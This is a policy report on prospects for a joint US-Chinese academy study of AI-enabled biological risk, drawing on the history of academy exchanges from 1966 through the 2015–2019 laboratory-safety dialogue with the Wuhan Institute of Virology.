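# Joint research by US and Chinese academies on AI-enabled biological risk

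## What the academies are and what they would be studying

The leading scientific academy in China is the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS). Its nearest American counterpart is the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine (the National Academies). Both elect distinguished scientists as members and advise their governments. The National Academies have held meetings with CAS and other Chinese organisations on emerging infections and laboratory safety since 2015. The two might also study together how much artificial intelligence (AI) adds to the chance that someone misuses biology or causes a biological accident. This added chance is called AI-enabled biological risk.

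As of 4 December 2026, no joint study of AI-enabled biological risk by the two academies appears to exist. English-language searches that day found no such study under way, no announcement of one, and no published proposal for the two academies to conduct one. The searches would have missed a plan that existed only in Chinese or in private letters between the academies.

### What comes nearest

The National Academies already have a group whose job is to look for joint work with China, the Subcommittee on US-China Scientific Engagement. Its main counterpart is CAS. The National Academies have asked the subcommittee to consider global problems where good policy depends on scientific cooperation, such as public health, and matters that governments find hard to discuss directly, such as the ethics of emerging technologies. A study of AI and biology would fit either description, but none appears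 in the published account of the subcommittee's work.

Meanwhile the National Academies are studying the subject without China. Their project *Strengthening Preparedness Against Novel Biological Threat Agents Enabled Through Artificial Intelligence*, still in progress, includes a consensus study. For such a study, the Academies appoint a committee that agrees on findings and recommendations, and independent reviewers then check the text. The project follows their *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). The National Academies describe the project's task as examining how to respond to biological threats designed with AI tools, and how the same tools could speed up work on medical countermeasures such as vaccines and drugs.

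Six of the 15 members on the committee list published by the National Academies work abroad: two in the United Kingdom and one each in South Korea, Singapore, India and South Africa. None works at a Chinese institution. The agenda for the National Academy of Medicine's *Preparing for a Future of AI-Enabled Biology* (2026), the August workshop that feeds into the study, includes speakers from Britain, Canada, India and Singapore, but none from an institution in China. Neither list comes with an explanation. Perhaps nobody in China was invited, or perhaps somebody declined, but the reason was not a general reluctance to include foreigners.

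Of the texts that part of CAS has endorsed, INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) comes closest to joint research. INHR is a non-profit organisation with offices in Geneva and the United States. With the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, it runs a dialogue among American, Chinese and other experts, mostly about military AI. In May 2024 the dialogue set up a working group on AI and biology, which produced the document's 20 recommendations. The endorsers include the American Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and a Chinese photosynthesis laboratory within a CAS centre for plant sciences, but one laboratory cannot commit the whole academy. The document also consists of policy recommendations rather than research.

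Groups outside the academies have also taken up the subject. NTI (the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit) and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association have jointly called for international efforts to assess emerging biological risks, including those from AI. The signatories of NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* include Yi Zeng of CAS and David Relman of Stanford University, though both signed as individuals. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, counts AI-related biosecurity among the problems that both countries share. Goldsmith's *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks* proposes cooperation on the danger from models that anyone can download, while ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* argues for putting checks on DNA orders on the agenda of official talks. The idea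 that the two countries should study this risk together is therefore not new, but nobody seems to have publicly proposed that the academies do it.

### Unequal partners

The word "academy" suggests two bodies of the same sort. They are not.

The National Academies are a private non-profit organisation. Congress chartered the National Academy of Sciences to advise the government, and the academies of engineering and medicine work under the same charter. A sponsor, which may or may not be a government department, pays for each study. The Academies list a private non-profit sponsor for both the project on AI-enabled threats and the China subcommittee. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international body that funds vaccine development, supported the August workshop.

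Committees of the National Academies read the literature, question witnesses and argue until they have a text that every member can sign. The Academies do not run laboratories of the kind a study like this might use. Committee members have jobs elsewhere, and those on the AI-enabled threats committee work at universities, at the research organisation RAND, and at companies including OpenAI and Microsoft.

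CAS is a state institution under the State Council, China's cabinet. Like the US National Academy of Sciences, it elects members and gives advice, but it also runs research institutes across the country and employs the scientists who work in them.

The Chinese Academy of Engineering is also a state body. It elects leading engineers, has a division for medicine and health, and carries out advisory studies for the government, but it has no comparable network of institutes. Of the Chinese academies, it probably works most like the US National Academies. The Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences runs research institutes and hospitals, shares its leadership with Peking Union Medical College, and answers to the national health authorities. Despite its name, it has little in common with the US National Academy of Medicine. It would bring clinical knowledge and experience with pathogens to the joint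 research.

One American organisation covers science, engineering and medicine, while China divides these fields among three organisations. A study of AI and biological risk involves all three fields, so an American invitation to CAS alone could leave out the people who know most about disease, or about building and securing computer systems.

Neither country's academies can speak for its government. A National Academies committee can publish a conclusion that the White House dislikes, and the White House can ignore it. Few people would mistake the report for American policy. Beijing would find it harder to disown a text that the Chinese Academy of Sciences signs as an institution, because the academy is part of the state. That makes its signature more valuable but also harder to get. On AI, the two governments have their own representatives. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb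 in Military Action, Bessent Says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng have met to set up a dialogue in which each country can notify the other of threats from the technology.

CAS, however, has the advantage in experiments. If a joint study needed to test AI models or do bench work, CAS could in principle assign it to one of its own institutes. The National Academies would have to find a university, company or government laboratory willing to take part, and each would have its own lawyers and concerns.

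The two sides also differ in whose permission they need. The National Academies need a sponsor and the approval of their own governing bodies. They do not need the President's consent to hold a meeting, although American law still limits what individual scientists may share. The leaders of CAS answer to the State Council, and China has treated biosecurity as part of national security since 2014. A joint study would probably need approval from above CAS before it could start, and again before anyone published the findings. An American committee used to settling its own wording might find the second approval harder to accept.

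### One Chinese term for two English ones

English-speaking specialists distinguish biosafety from biosecurity. Biosafety measures, such as a filter on a laboratory's air outlet, prevent people from accidentally exposing themselves to a germ or letting it escape. Biosecurity measures, such as a lock on the laboratory's freezer, prevent theft, misuse and deliberate release, and they protect data, equipment and know-how as well as germs.

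INHR extended both ideas to AI in the glossary to its recommendations. Its definition of biosafety includes guarding against faults in an AI model that could lead to serious accidents, such as confidently false answers. Its definition of biosecurity includes preventing the theft of sensitive biological data and of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which are needed to run a copy of it.

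The ordinary Chinese term *shengwu anquan* covers both biosafety and biosecurity, because *anquan* means both safety and security. China's Biosecurity Law of 2020 uses this term and covers more than either English word does, including infectious disease, laboratory safety, biotechnology, genetic resources and invasive species. English-language writing about the Chinese system sometimes uses both words, as Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do in the title *China's biosafety/biosecurity governance*.

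INHR recommends that governments differentiate between risks that arise from "considerations such as biosafety and biosecurity". The ordinary Chinese term for both is *shengwu anquan*, so a joint text that used it would lose the distinction in its Chinese version.

A translator would notice that problem, but some misunderstandings go unnoticed, and those are worse. Suppose a joint committee agrees that high-containment laboratories should improve their biosecurity. The American members have in mind guards, locks and background checks. Their Chinese colleagues, reading the translation, may think of protective suits and waste treatment. Both sides would then sign the recommendation without realizing they had agreed to different things. Chinese does have a narrower term for biosecurity, *shengwu anbao*, which appears in some translations of international documents, but it is less familiar. The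 practical remedy is to write a glossary in both languages first and to state in each finding whether it concerns accidents or deliberate acts.

Dual-use research is done for good ends, but its results could also help someone cause harm. A study of how a virus evades the immune system, for example, may help someone design a vaccine or make one fail. An information hazard is true information whose spread could help someone do damage. The terms overlap, but a study can create an information hazard without doing any biology, as when a committee lists the weak points in a country's defences.

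### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats call talks between governments Track I. Track II talks are between unofficial experts, on matters their governments care about. The experts can suggest ideas, admit doubts and change their minds without committing their governments to anything.

The US and China have held talks on AI on both tracks. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes a Track II dialogue on AI and national security that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have convened since 2019, and which it says helped prepare the ground for a Track I meeting in Geneva in May 2024. The current official channel is the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two governments had agreed to hold it,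 with a meeting due by November. Its scope looks narrow, as experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a system for notifying each other of dangerous incidents but not technological cooperation.

An academy study would fall between the two tracks. It looks like Track II on the American side, where the participants are private citizens and the organisation is private, but half official on the Chinese side because CAS belongs to the state. People in the field sometimes call such mixed arrangements Track 1.5. The arrangement is useful because findings can reach Chinese officials by a short route. But an American scientist may believe she is having a frank private conversation while her Chinese colleague has to treat it as official business.

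### Two ways AI could matter

The risk itself comes from two rather different kinds of software.

A general-purpose model, such as those behind chatbots, is an AI model that learns from broad data and can do many tasks. In biology, someone can describe what they are trying to do, and the model can explain a method, suggest why an experiment failed, or turn a dense paper into a list of steps. Almost all of this is useful to honest people. The worry is that someone who wants to do harm but lacks the training can now get expert help at any hour. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense argues in the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* that large language models can already give meaningful technical guidance across the process of engineering a pathogen.

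Any practical difference this guidance makes is called uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the resources they had before. If a model repeats what is in a textbook that the user could have found and followed, the uplift is close to zero, even if the answer looks alarming.

A biological AI model is trained on biological data, such as genomes or protein structures, to do tasks in the life sciences. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra contrasts chatbots with biology tools that produce DNA and RNA sequences instead of text. A drug developer might ask such a tool for a protein that sticks to a tumour cell, and someone else might ask for a more harmful version of a toxin. These tools are generally most useful to people who already know some biology, because the user has to frame the request and judge the result. The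 concern is therefore more that a capable team could make something nobody could make before than that beginners could misuse the tools.

Neither sort of model makes anything physical by itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) points out that someone would still have to synthesise and test an AI-generated design, which may not work. Most laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies, which creates an opportunity to stop dangerous orders. In synthesis screening, makers of custom DNA and RNA check who the customer is and compare the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins before deciding whether to fill it. The Congressional Research Service cites a warning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that current screening tools might fail to detect novel sequences of concern designed by an AI model.

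The two kinds of model are also becoming harder to distinguish. A general-purpose model can operate a biological design tool for a user who could not operate it alone, and some automated laboratories run experiments with little human involvement. INHR therefore recommended testing models, robots and other tools as a connected system, not one model at a time.

The distinction still affects the academies' access to models. The strongest general-purpose models belong to companies, so a joint committee examining one closely would depend on the company's cooperation and on the law of its home country. Biological AI models often come from academic laboratories, where the academies' members work, so their builders would be easier to reach. However, a design tool that is safe to discuss in general terms may be unsafe to test together in detail.

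## Joint work by US and Chinese academies since 1966

In 1966, American scientists set up a committee to seek contact with China. The two countries' academies have worked together, with interruptions, since the 1970s. Some of this work has produced joint studies, in which people from both countries agree on a text and put their names to it. Most of it has consisted of meetings, which usually lead to a summary of what each speaker said. Such a summary does not commit the other participants to those views.

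| Activity | Partners | Format and product | Who paid | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee on Scholarly Communication with the People's Republic of China, from 1966 | US National Academy of Sciences (NAS), two American scholarly councils, Chinese hosts | Delegations, research grants and a newsletter, but no joint findings | Federal and private sponsors | Washington office reportedly closed in 1996 for lack of money |
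| Arms control dialogue, from 1988 | NAS arms control committee, Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control | Private talks without public reports | Public and private sponsors on the American side; a state commission first sponsored the Chinese group | Still in progress |
| Nuclear security glossary, 2006–2008 | The same two groups | Agreed text in both languages | US Department of Energy | Publication in 2008; a glossary by five governments followed in 2015 |
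| Energy and air pollution studies, about 2000–2010 | National Academies, CAS, Chinese Academy of Engineering | Joint reports with agreed findings | Not known | Last report in 2010 |
| Workshop on the Biological Weapons Convention, Beijing, 2010 | NAS, CAS, international science bodies | Workshop summary, then an international committee's findings | Not known | Both reports came out in 2011 |
| Synthetic biology symposia, 2011–2012 | Science and engineering academies of the US, China and Britain | Summary report | Not known | Report in 2013 |
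| Human gene editing summits, 2015, 2018 and 2023 | NAS, National Academy of Medicine, Royal Society and others; CAS in 2015, the Academy of Sciences of Hong Kong in 2018, no Chinese academy in 2023 | Summaries, and statements by the organisers | Not known | CAS did not co-host after 2015 |
| Sustainability workshops, 2022–2024 | National Academies, CAS | Three summaries | Not known | Series complete |

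The details of the energy studies, the Beijing workshop, the symposia and the summits come from general knowledge and still need checking against the published reports.

### Exchanges of scholars

The NAS founded the scholarly committee with the Social Science Research Council and the American Council of Learned Societies. At first it had almost nobody in China to communicate with. *An 'exceedingly delicate undertaking'*, a history of American efforts between 1966 and 1978, concludes that the committee initially failed but eventually reopened China to American scientists.

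President Nixon's visit to Beijing in 1972 made exchanges possible. The historian Wang (2019) writes in *Controlled Exchanges* that the Chinese government preferred to deal with private American organisations until the two countries established diplomatic relations in 1979. Beijing did not want official exchanges while Washington still recognised Taiwan, so the committee's private status was an advantage.

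The joint work began with safe subjects that had little to do with weapons and in which Chinese hosts had something to show visitors. The National Academies' *CSCPRC Programs, 1972-1985* lists delegations on medicine, archaeology and early childhood education in 1973, and on acupuncture anaesthesia, herbal pharmacology, plant studies, seismology and linguistics in 1974. The CSCPRC also gave individuals one-year grants for research in China, mainly in Chinese studies and the natural sciences.

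After the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, the NAS office in Beijing closed for 14 months. Andrews (1990), in *People*, said its reopening restored the main channel between scholars in the two countries.

The committee survived that break but apparently closed later for lack of money. Grantome, a website that copies grant records, lists a federal award of $56,594 for 1993–94, which paid for two issues of the committee's newsletter, *China exchange news*, a new edition of a guide for researchers going to China, and part of an index. An unfinished Wikipedia draft by CWH, *Committee on Scholarly Communication with the People's Republic of China*, says that falling federal and private support forced the Washington office to close in 1996. The draft is a weak source that gets the date of China's first atomic test wrong, but the 1996 closing date is consistent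 with the newsletter's last issue, from spring of that year.

### Joint studies of energy and air pollution

The clearest examples of joint studies with agreed findings are about energy and air pollution. The National Academies, CAS and the Chinese Academy of Engineering began with *Cooperation in the Energy Futures of China and the United States* (2000). *Personal Cars and China* (2003), which the National Academies wrote with the Chinese Academy of Engineering, examined the effects of rising car ownership in China. The partners compared Pittsburgh and Los Angeles with the Chinese cities of Huainan and Dalian in *Energy Futures and Urban Air Pollution* (2008). *The Power of Renewables* (2010) compared the two countries' prospects for wind, solar and other renewable power.

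These subjects suited a joint committee because both countries faced the same problems and each had data and experience the other could use. Los Angeles, for example, had already spent decades reducing its smog, while Chinese cities were growing fast and still choosing their power plants and transport. Although bad pollution readings might embarrass local officials, sharing them would not help anyone attack a city.

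A study of AI and biology could share some of these advantages, since an epidemic in either country could reach the other. However, publishing a finding that a particular AI model helps people make a pathogen is more dangerous than publishing smog readings.

### Private talks about nuclear weapons

The academies chose to discuss nuclear weapons in private. The NAS set up its Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC) in 1980 to talk to Soviet scientists. In 1988 CISAC's chairman, the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, tried to start similar talks with China.

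Panofsky was already advising the Chinese government on a particle collider that CAS was building in Beijing, and Chinese leaders trusted him. The presidents of the NAS and CAS arranged for him to meet in May 1988 with about 30 Chinese scientists, including several who worked on nuclear weapons.

The president of CAS took part, but he could not decide whether the talks would continue. According to Wang, that decision depended on Zhu Guangya, the technical leader of China's nuclear weapons programme, who was on the list of participants but stayed away. T. D. Lee, a Chinese American physicist who knew both men, arranged a lunch at which Zhu promised to do his best. Zhu also needed permission from the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces.

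A study of AI and biological risk would probably also need approval from someone above CAS. The Americans would have to find out who that is, and preferably find someone that person trusts.

The first formal talks took place over two days in October 1988. The Chinese participants reported to Zhu every night, and he suggested questions to ask and opinions to express. The Americans do not seem to have known this. When Panofsky gave him a short report on the talks at the closing banquet, he noticed that Zhu did not seem interested in the details.

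But the Chinese scientists did more than read out instructions. In private conversations, Panofsky and his colleagues heard that China had softened its conditions for joining arms control talks. At a later meeting Zhu, who had spent his career building nuclear weapons, said that people had exaggerated the weapons' military significance.

Tiananmen interrupted these talks too. Meetings planned for the United States in 1989 or 1990 apparently never happened, and the two sides did not meet again until October 1991, in Irvine, California. That year China set up the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control as CISAC's counterpart. The group was sponsored first by a state defence commission and later by a nominally non-governmental peace association. All the group's members were government employees. Zhu declined to seek money from foreign foundations, while CISAC has had both public and private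 sponsors.

It is hard to tell how much the talks achieved. Richard Garwin, CISAC's longest-serving member, credited them with helping lead China to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. Panofsky thought they had probably helped persuade China to give up its claim to "peaceful nuclear explosions" (nuclear blasts for civilian purposes). He Zuoxiu, a Chinese participant, changed his mind about such explosions but insisted that he did so because of nuclear pollution, not Panofsky's argument. Wang does not claim to know who was right, because the talks produced no open reports and many Chinese archives are closed.

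Privacy made the talks possible, but keeping a risk study private would defeat much of its purpose, because doctors, laboratory managers and AI companies could not act on its findings.

The talks also led indirectly to practical cooperation between the two countries' nuclear weapons laboratories. In one project, American laboratories supplied sensors, computers and software for a demonstration of how to guard and count nuclear material. This programme ended in 1999, amid the controversy over the Cox Report, in which a congressional committee accused China of stealing American nuclear secrets. The talks between CISAC and the Chinese group continued. Equipment and technical help are probably easier to attack in Congress than talks are, and a joint study that included laboratory work or tests of AI models would face the same problem.

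The National Academies' *CISAC Security Dialogues* lists the talks with China as ongoing. One set covers nuclear weapons and another covers cyber security, with Chinese military institutes taking part. The National Academies keep their work with CAS virologists on infectious disease and laboratory safety separate from both.

### The nuclear security glossary

The arms control talks eventually produced a joint publication, the National Academies' *English-Chinese Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary* (2008), which contains about 1,000 terms. After nearly 20 years of meetings, the two groups knew that they sometimes used the same term to mean different things, even with good interpreters. In April 2006 they decided that a glossary would be feasible and useful.

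The Chinese group drew up the first list of terms. The two teams then worked by email and met in Beijing in September 2006 and March 2007. Experts in both countries reviewed the draft separately, and the teams settled the final list in November 2007. Presses in Washington and Beijing published the book, and the two institutions shared the copyright.

Most terms in the glossary needed only a translation, so the teams paired the English with the Chinese. Where a term was clear in one language but had several possible meanings in the other, they wrote a common definition and printed it in both languages. Some terms had more than one meaning even within a single language, for example because soldiers and diplomats used them differently. The teams usually agreed on a translation for these and listed the different meanings beside it.

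The teams listed the different meanings, so they did not have to pretend to agree. The same approach would work for *shengwu anquan*, the Chinese term for both biosafety and biosecurity.

The National Academies classify the glossary as a consensus study report, and it went through their normal review. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, paid for the project. The glossary led to a shorter official project, in which the governments of the United States, China, France, Russia and Britain agreed on a glossary of key nuclear terms and presented it to a treaty conference in 2015.

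Still, the glossary is a modest precedent for a study of AI and biological risk. The two sides agreed on definitions, but not on how likely any event is or whose policy is at fault. CAS was not a partner, although two of the ten Chinese reviewers were CAS members. Most of the Chinese team came from two institutes in the nuclear weapons programme.

### Workshops, symposia and summits on biology

The activity that comes closest to a joint study of biological risk began with a workshop in Beijing in late 2010 on scientific developments relevant to the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans biological weapons. CAS hosted the workshop and organised it with the NAS and several international scientific organisations. An international committee then wrote *Life Sciences and Related Fields* (2011), which contains agreed findings about how the science was changing, including that biological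 knowledge and skills were spreading to more people and places.

Chinese and American scientists have already agreed on findings that bear on biological weapons, with CAS as a partner. Three things made this easier than a study of AI would be. The committee had members from many countries, so nobody could present its report as a deal between Washington and Beijing. The report covered general trends instead of the dangers of particular products. It also had an obvious audience, because the countries in the treaty, including China and the United States, were about to hold a review conference. A joint committee on AI could copy the first two arrangements, but its report would be less detailed as a result.

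The next project was a less ambitious series of symposia on synthetic biology, the design and construction of new biological parts and organisms. Six academies held them in London, Shanghai and Washington in 2011 and 2012: the NAS and the US National Academy of Engineering, CAS and the Chinese Academy of Engineering, and Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering. *Positioning Synthetic Biology to Meet the Challenges of the 21st Century* (2013) summarised the discussions. Because the engineering academies took part, the symposia included both people who wanted to build things with biology and people who studied it, a mixture that a meeting on AI and biology would also need.

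In December 2015, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the US National Academy of Sciences, the US National Academy of Medicine and the Royal Society hosted the first international summit on human gene editing in Washington. The organising committee said that it would be irresponsible to edit human embryos for use in pregnancy until scientists had resolved the safety problems and there was broad agreement in society.

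The second summit took place in Hong Kong in November 2018. The Academy of Sciences of Hong Kong was the local host, and CAS was not among the organisers. Just before the summit opened, news broke that He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, had edited embryos that became twin girls. He defended his work on stage, and by the end of the meeting the organisers had issued a statement calling it irresponsible. They could respond quickly because they had already gathered many of the leading experts.

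The Royal Society organised the third summit, in London in March 2023, with the UK Academy of Medical Sciences, the two American academies and The World Academy of Sciences, which represents scientists in developing countries. No Chinese academy helped organise it, although speakers from China took part. The organisers said that editing embryos for pregnancy was still unacceptable.

The summit statements went further than a summary because the organisers agreed on them, but each was only a few paragraphs long and did not take the months of work that a study requires. A similar statement may be a realistic first step for AI and biology, because a short text that both sides' scientists can sign is easier to produce than a report and still gives the two governments something to respond to.

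### Sustainability workshops while relations were poor

By the time of the London summit, scientific collaboration between the two countries was declining. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* reports that papers with authors from both countries fell from about 55,000 in 2017 to about 45,000 in 2022. The National Academies and CAS still held a series of three workshops on sustainability between 2022 and 2024.

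The leaders of both organisations had prepared for this work earlier. Marcia McNutt, then president of the NAS, led a delegation to China in 2018, and a CAS delegation came to the United States in 2019 for a joint workshop on sustainable cities. The pandemic stopped the visits, but the two organisations kept in close contact. In early 2022 the National Academies created their subcommittee on scientific engagement with China, whose discussions led to the workshops.

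The first of these meetings, on biodiversity, took place on 27–29 July 2022. Participants gathered in Washington and Beijing or joined online, so nobody had to cross the Pacific while travel was still difficult. The presidents of both academies gave opening remarks. A week later, Beijing suspended official climate talks with Washington over House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

The academies continued with a second workshop in Irvine, California, on 20–21 June 2023, again with some people joining online. It covered planetary health, meaning human health and the condition of the natural systems people depend on. McNutt spoke, and CAS president Hou Jianguo sent a letter for a colleague to read out. The third workshop, on food systems, met in Budapest on 21–22 November 2024. The series had been due to end in 2023, so it finished about a year late. The National Academies now list it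 as complete.

The National Academies' description of the series gives no reason for choosing Budapest. Meeting in a third country may have made visas and travel approvals easier to get, and it spared both sides the political awkwardness of hosting or visiting the other.

The choice of sustainability as the subject also helped. The National Academies' *China-U.S. Scientific Engagement* (2022) explains that many universities were already researching sustainability, and that many American universities had campuses in China working on it. Both governments had also signed up to the United Nations' development goals and, in 2021, issued a joint declaration on climate action, which McNutt mentioned in Irvine. Scientists who attended could therefore point to a policy that their own government had approved.

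The workshops also required little of participants. At the first one, for example, the American botanist Peter Raven proposed five areas for cooperation, including quick surveys of well-known groups of plants and animals and close study of selected sites in both countries. The summary records these as his suggestions. Nobody had to vote on them, find money for them or defend them to an official in Beijing or a member of Congress. This made the series easier to continue, but it also meant that three workshops over more than two years produced no agreed findings.

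AI would be a harder subject. According to the Quincy Institute, joint papers on advanced neural networks, the technology behind most current AI, fell by 54 percent over ten years, while joint papers on genetic associations and epidemiology rose by 78 percent. A joint study of AI and biology would probably be easier to begin from the biology, where many of the two countries' scientists still want to work together.

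The Irvine workshop covered infectious disease in a similar way. Under the heading of planetary health, John Drake of the University of Georgia described his research on how Ebola passes from animals to people. George Gao, a virologist at the CAS Institute of Microbiology, said that sharing the genome of the COVID-19 virus had allowed scientists to develop vaccines quickly, and warned of more pandemics.

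## The dialogue on infectious disease and laboratory safety, 2015 onwards

The National Academies and CAS began holding meetings on infectious disease and laboratory safety in 2015. Virologists and laboratory directors from both countries discussed how to edit the genes of dangerous germs and how to stop such germs from escaping. These meetings are the closest the academies have come to a joint study of AI and biological risk. They are also a warning, because the Chinese participants included scientists from the Wuhan Institute of Virology (WIV), which later came under suspicion over the origin of COVID-19.

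WIV belongs to CAS. After the SARS epidemic of 2002–03, China decided to build laboratories at biosafety level 4 (BSL-4), the highest level of containment, for work on viruses such as Ebola. WIV finished mainland China's first in 2015, with French help. Scientific American reported that China planned to have five to seven by 2025 and that some foreign scientists worried about pathogens escaping. The United States already had several BSL-4 laboratories. The Chinese needed people to teach them how to run one, and the Americans had good reason to get to know those in charge of the new ones.

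### Four workshops and a plan for a fifth

Many of the details are public only because the US Department of Education investigated the University of Texas's foreign ties in 2020. The university's lawyer, Wernick, listed the dates of four workshops and many of the attendees in *UT System Supplemental Response to Department of Education April 24, 2020 Notice* (2020).

| Dates | Place | Organisers and hosts | Main subjects |
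|---|---|---|---|
| 29–30 September 2015 | Not known | NAS, CAS | Not known |
| 17–19 May 2017 | Wuhan | NAS, CAS, WIV | Gene editing, outbreaks, running high-containment laboratories |
| 16–18 January 2018 | Galveston, Texas | NAS, CAS, University of Texas Medical Branch | Emerging infections, public health, engineering of containment buildings |
| 8–10 January 2019 | Harbin | NAS, CAS, Chinese Academy of Agricultural Sciences | Gene editing in pathogen research |
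| October or November 2019 (planned) | Kunming | NAS, Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences | Vaccines, research on primates |

It is not clear who paid. The National Academies name no sponsor on the project's web page.

The Wuhan workshop has the fullest surviving programme. A user of a Chinese virology forum, rentianyixu (2017), posted it in advance under the workshop's Chinese name, *第二届中美新发传染病实验室安全与全球卫生安全挑战会议*. Yuan Zhiming, who ran WIV's BSL-4 laboratory, was to chair the workshop with David Franz of the US Army's infectious disease institute. The opening session covered gene editing and gain-of-function research, which gives a germ new or stronger abilities. David Relman of Stanford was to speak on the promise and dangers of genome engineering, and a WIV scientist was to speak on building a working synthetic insect virus. Later sessions covered coronaviruses in animals, the accreditation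 of Chinese laboratories, and the rules on shipping dangerous germs between countries.

Scientists on both sides were therefore willing to put dual-use research on a shared agenda, but the organisers left little time to debate it. They fitted 24 talks into two days, with five minutes for questions after each and 45 minutes at the end for conclusions. Participants were due to visit the new BSL-4 laboratory on the third day. They would have seen it before research on Ebola and two other dangerous viruses began there, because Chinese health officials did not approve that work until that August.

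At least eight scientists from China attended the Galveston workshop the following January, including Shi Zhengli, WIV's leading coronavirus researcher, and two scientists from China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC). Yuan had planned to attend, but Wernick says visa problems stopped him. Similar problems could keep a chairman of a joint study from attending the regular meetings it depends on.

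The talks in Harbin dealt more directly with how to control risky research. The Center for Biosafety Research and Strategy at Tianjin University (2019) reported that one of its scholars, Xue Yang, spoke there about China's efforts to manage dual-use risks. Participants also discussed possible norms for using gene editing on pathogens.

The National Academy of Sciences published a summary of a similar workshop with India, *Indo-U.S. Workshop on Challenges of Emerging Infections and Global Health Safety* (2016). It does not seem to have published one for any of the Chinese workshops, so the academies had no public account to show when people later asked what the Americans had been doing in Wuhan.

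It is unclear whether the Kunming meeting took place, because no programme, list of participants or report of it seems to be public. The National Academy of Sciences' *U.S. China Dialogue on the Challenges of Emerging Infections, Laboratory Safety* (2019), a draft from May 2019, includes the plan for the meeting but leaves the exact date open. Wernick did not mention the meeting in August 2020, but this is weak evidence that it did not happen, because the government had asked him mainly about conferences between 2014 and 2018.

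### The agreement between Galveston and Wuhan

The most concrete result claimed for the dialogue is a partnership between two laboratories. James Le Duc, who helped organise the Wuhan workshop, directed the Galveston National Laboratory, a BSL-4 laboratory at the University of Texas Medical Branch.

The partnership between the Galveston National Laboratory and the Wuhan Institute of Virology is older than the dialogue. Galveston's *The Galveston National Lab and Wuhan Institute of Virology* (2020) dates it to 2013 and credits the academies only with helping it develop. Le Duc wrote in a 2014 email that Galveston had already "invested considerably" in Wuhan, according to US government records obtained by Judicial Watch (2021), a conservative legal group. The academies gave scientists from the two laboratories more chances to meet.

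The laboratories then signed a five-year memorandum of understanding. The NAS wrote in its Kunming draft that they signed it after the January 2018 workshop, but Rep. Roy's office (2022), which examined a released copy, dates it to 20 October 2017. The earlier date is probably right, because the agreement was due to end in October 2022. If so, they signed it after the Wuhan workshop.

Under the memorandum, the laboratories planned to do joint research and share resources, including viruses, but most of what followed was training. In April 2018, for example, two WIV scientists spent two and a half days in Galveston learning good practice for BSL-3 laboratories, one level below the maximum. One of them, Han Xia, had spent three years there as a postdoctoral researcher.

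That October the two directors published a joint editorial in *Science*, *Network for safe and secure labs* (Le Duc and Yuan, 2018), proposing that the world's maximum-containment laboratories form a network. More than 50 such laboratories were in operation, under construction or in advanced planning. Members could agree on training standards, lend each other experienced staff and share specimens. Le Duc and Yuan thought a network would also help with ordinary problems, such as neighbours who did not want a laboratory nearby, or yearly running costs of 5 to 10 percent of the construction cost. They admitted that they themselves had not yet found money for joint research or a way to exchange specimens.

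According to the NAS draft, the director of China CDC and the heads of the institutes that ran China's three BSL-4 laboratories backed the idea in Harbin and started planning an international meeting. This may be the dialogue's best result, since winning over the heads of several institutions is harder than arranging training between two. But the network does not seem to have gone further before the pandemic.

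### What happened when the outbreak began

The new coronavirus appeared in Wuhan less than a year after the Harbin workshop. The scientists had spent four years getting to know one another in preparation for such an emergency. Le Duc was hopeful at first, writing early in 2020 that relations in public health and research remained "open and positive" while the two countries were quarrelling over other matters (Le Duc, 2020).

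U.S. Right to Know, an American non-profit that campaigns for public records, reported in *Wuhan lab can delete data in ‘explosive’ legal agreement with U.S. lab* that Le Duc's own laboratory in Galveston faced delays in obtaining a sample of the virus from its partner, WIV. It got its first sample from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention instead. The delay may not have been WIV's choice, since Le Duc and Yuan had already called the exchange of specimens an unsolved problem, and Chinese officials were likely to decide what left the country in an emergency.

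Scientists could still write to each other. In April 2020, Le Duc sent Shi a draft description of her institute's work and invited her to change it as she liked. He expected to use it to brief members of Congress and their staff. The emails appear in U.S. Right to Know's *U.S. virologist let Wuhan scientists revise his Congressional briefing*. Shi declined to speak to him about Republican calls for an investigation of her laboratory, but she sent scientific papers and returned the draft. UTMB said that Le Duc only wanted to check that he had described her research accurately, and that nothing came of the exchange.

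Scientists normally check facts with the person who did the research, but this looks different when that person's laboratory is under suspicion. Le Duc would have done better to tell the congressional staff that he had asked her. The same problem could arise in a joint study of AI if an accident happened in one of the two countries. American members would need to know beforehand whether they could consult their Chinese colleagues about an accident, and whom they had to tell if they did.

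### Records requests and the memorandum

U.S. Right to Know obtained the memorandum under a Texas public records law and published its terms in April 2022. One clause made everything in the collaboration confidential. It also let either laboratory ask the other to return or destroy "secret files, materials and equipment" without keeping backups, even after the agreement ended.

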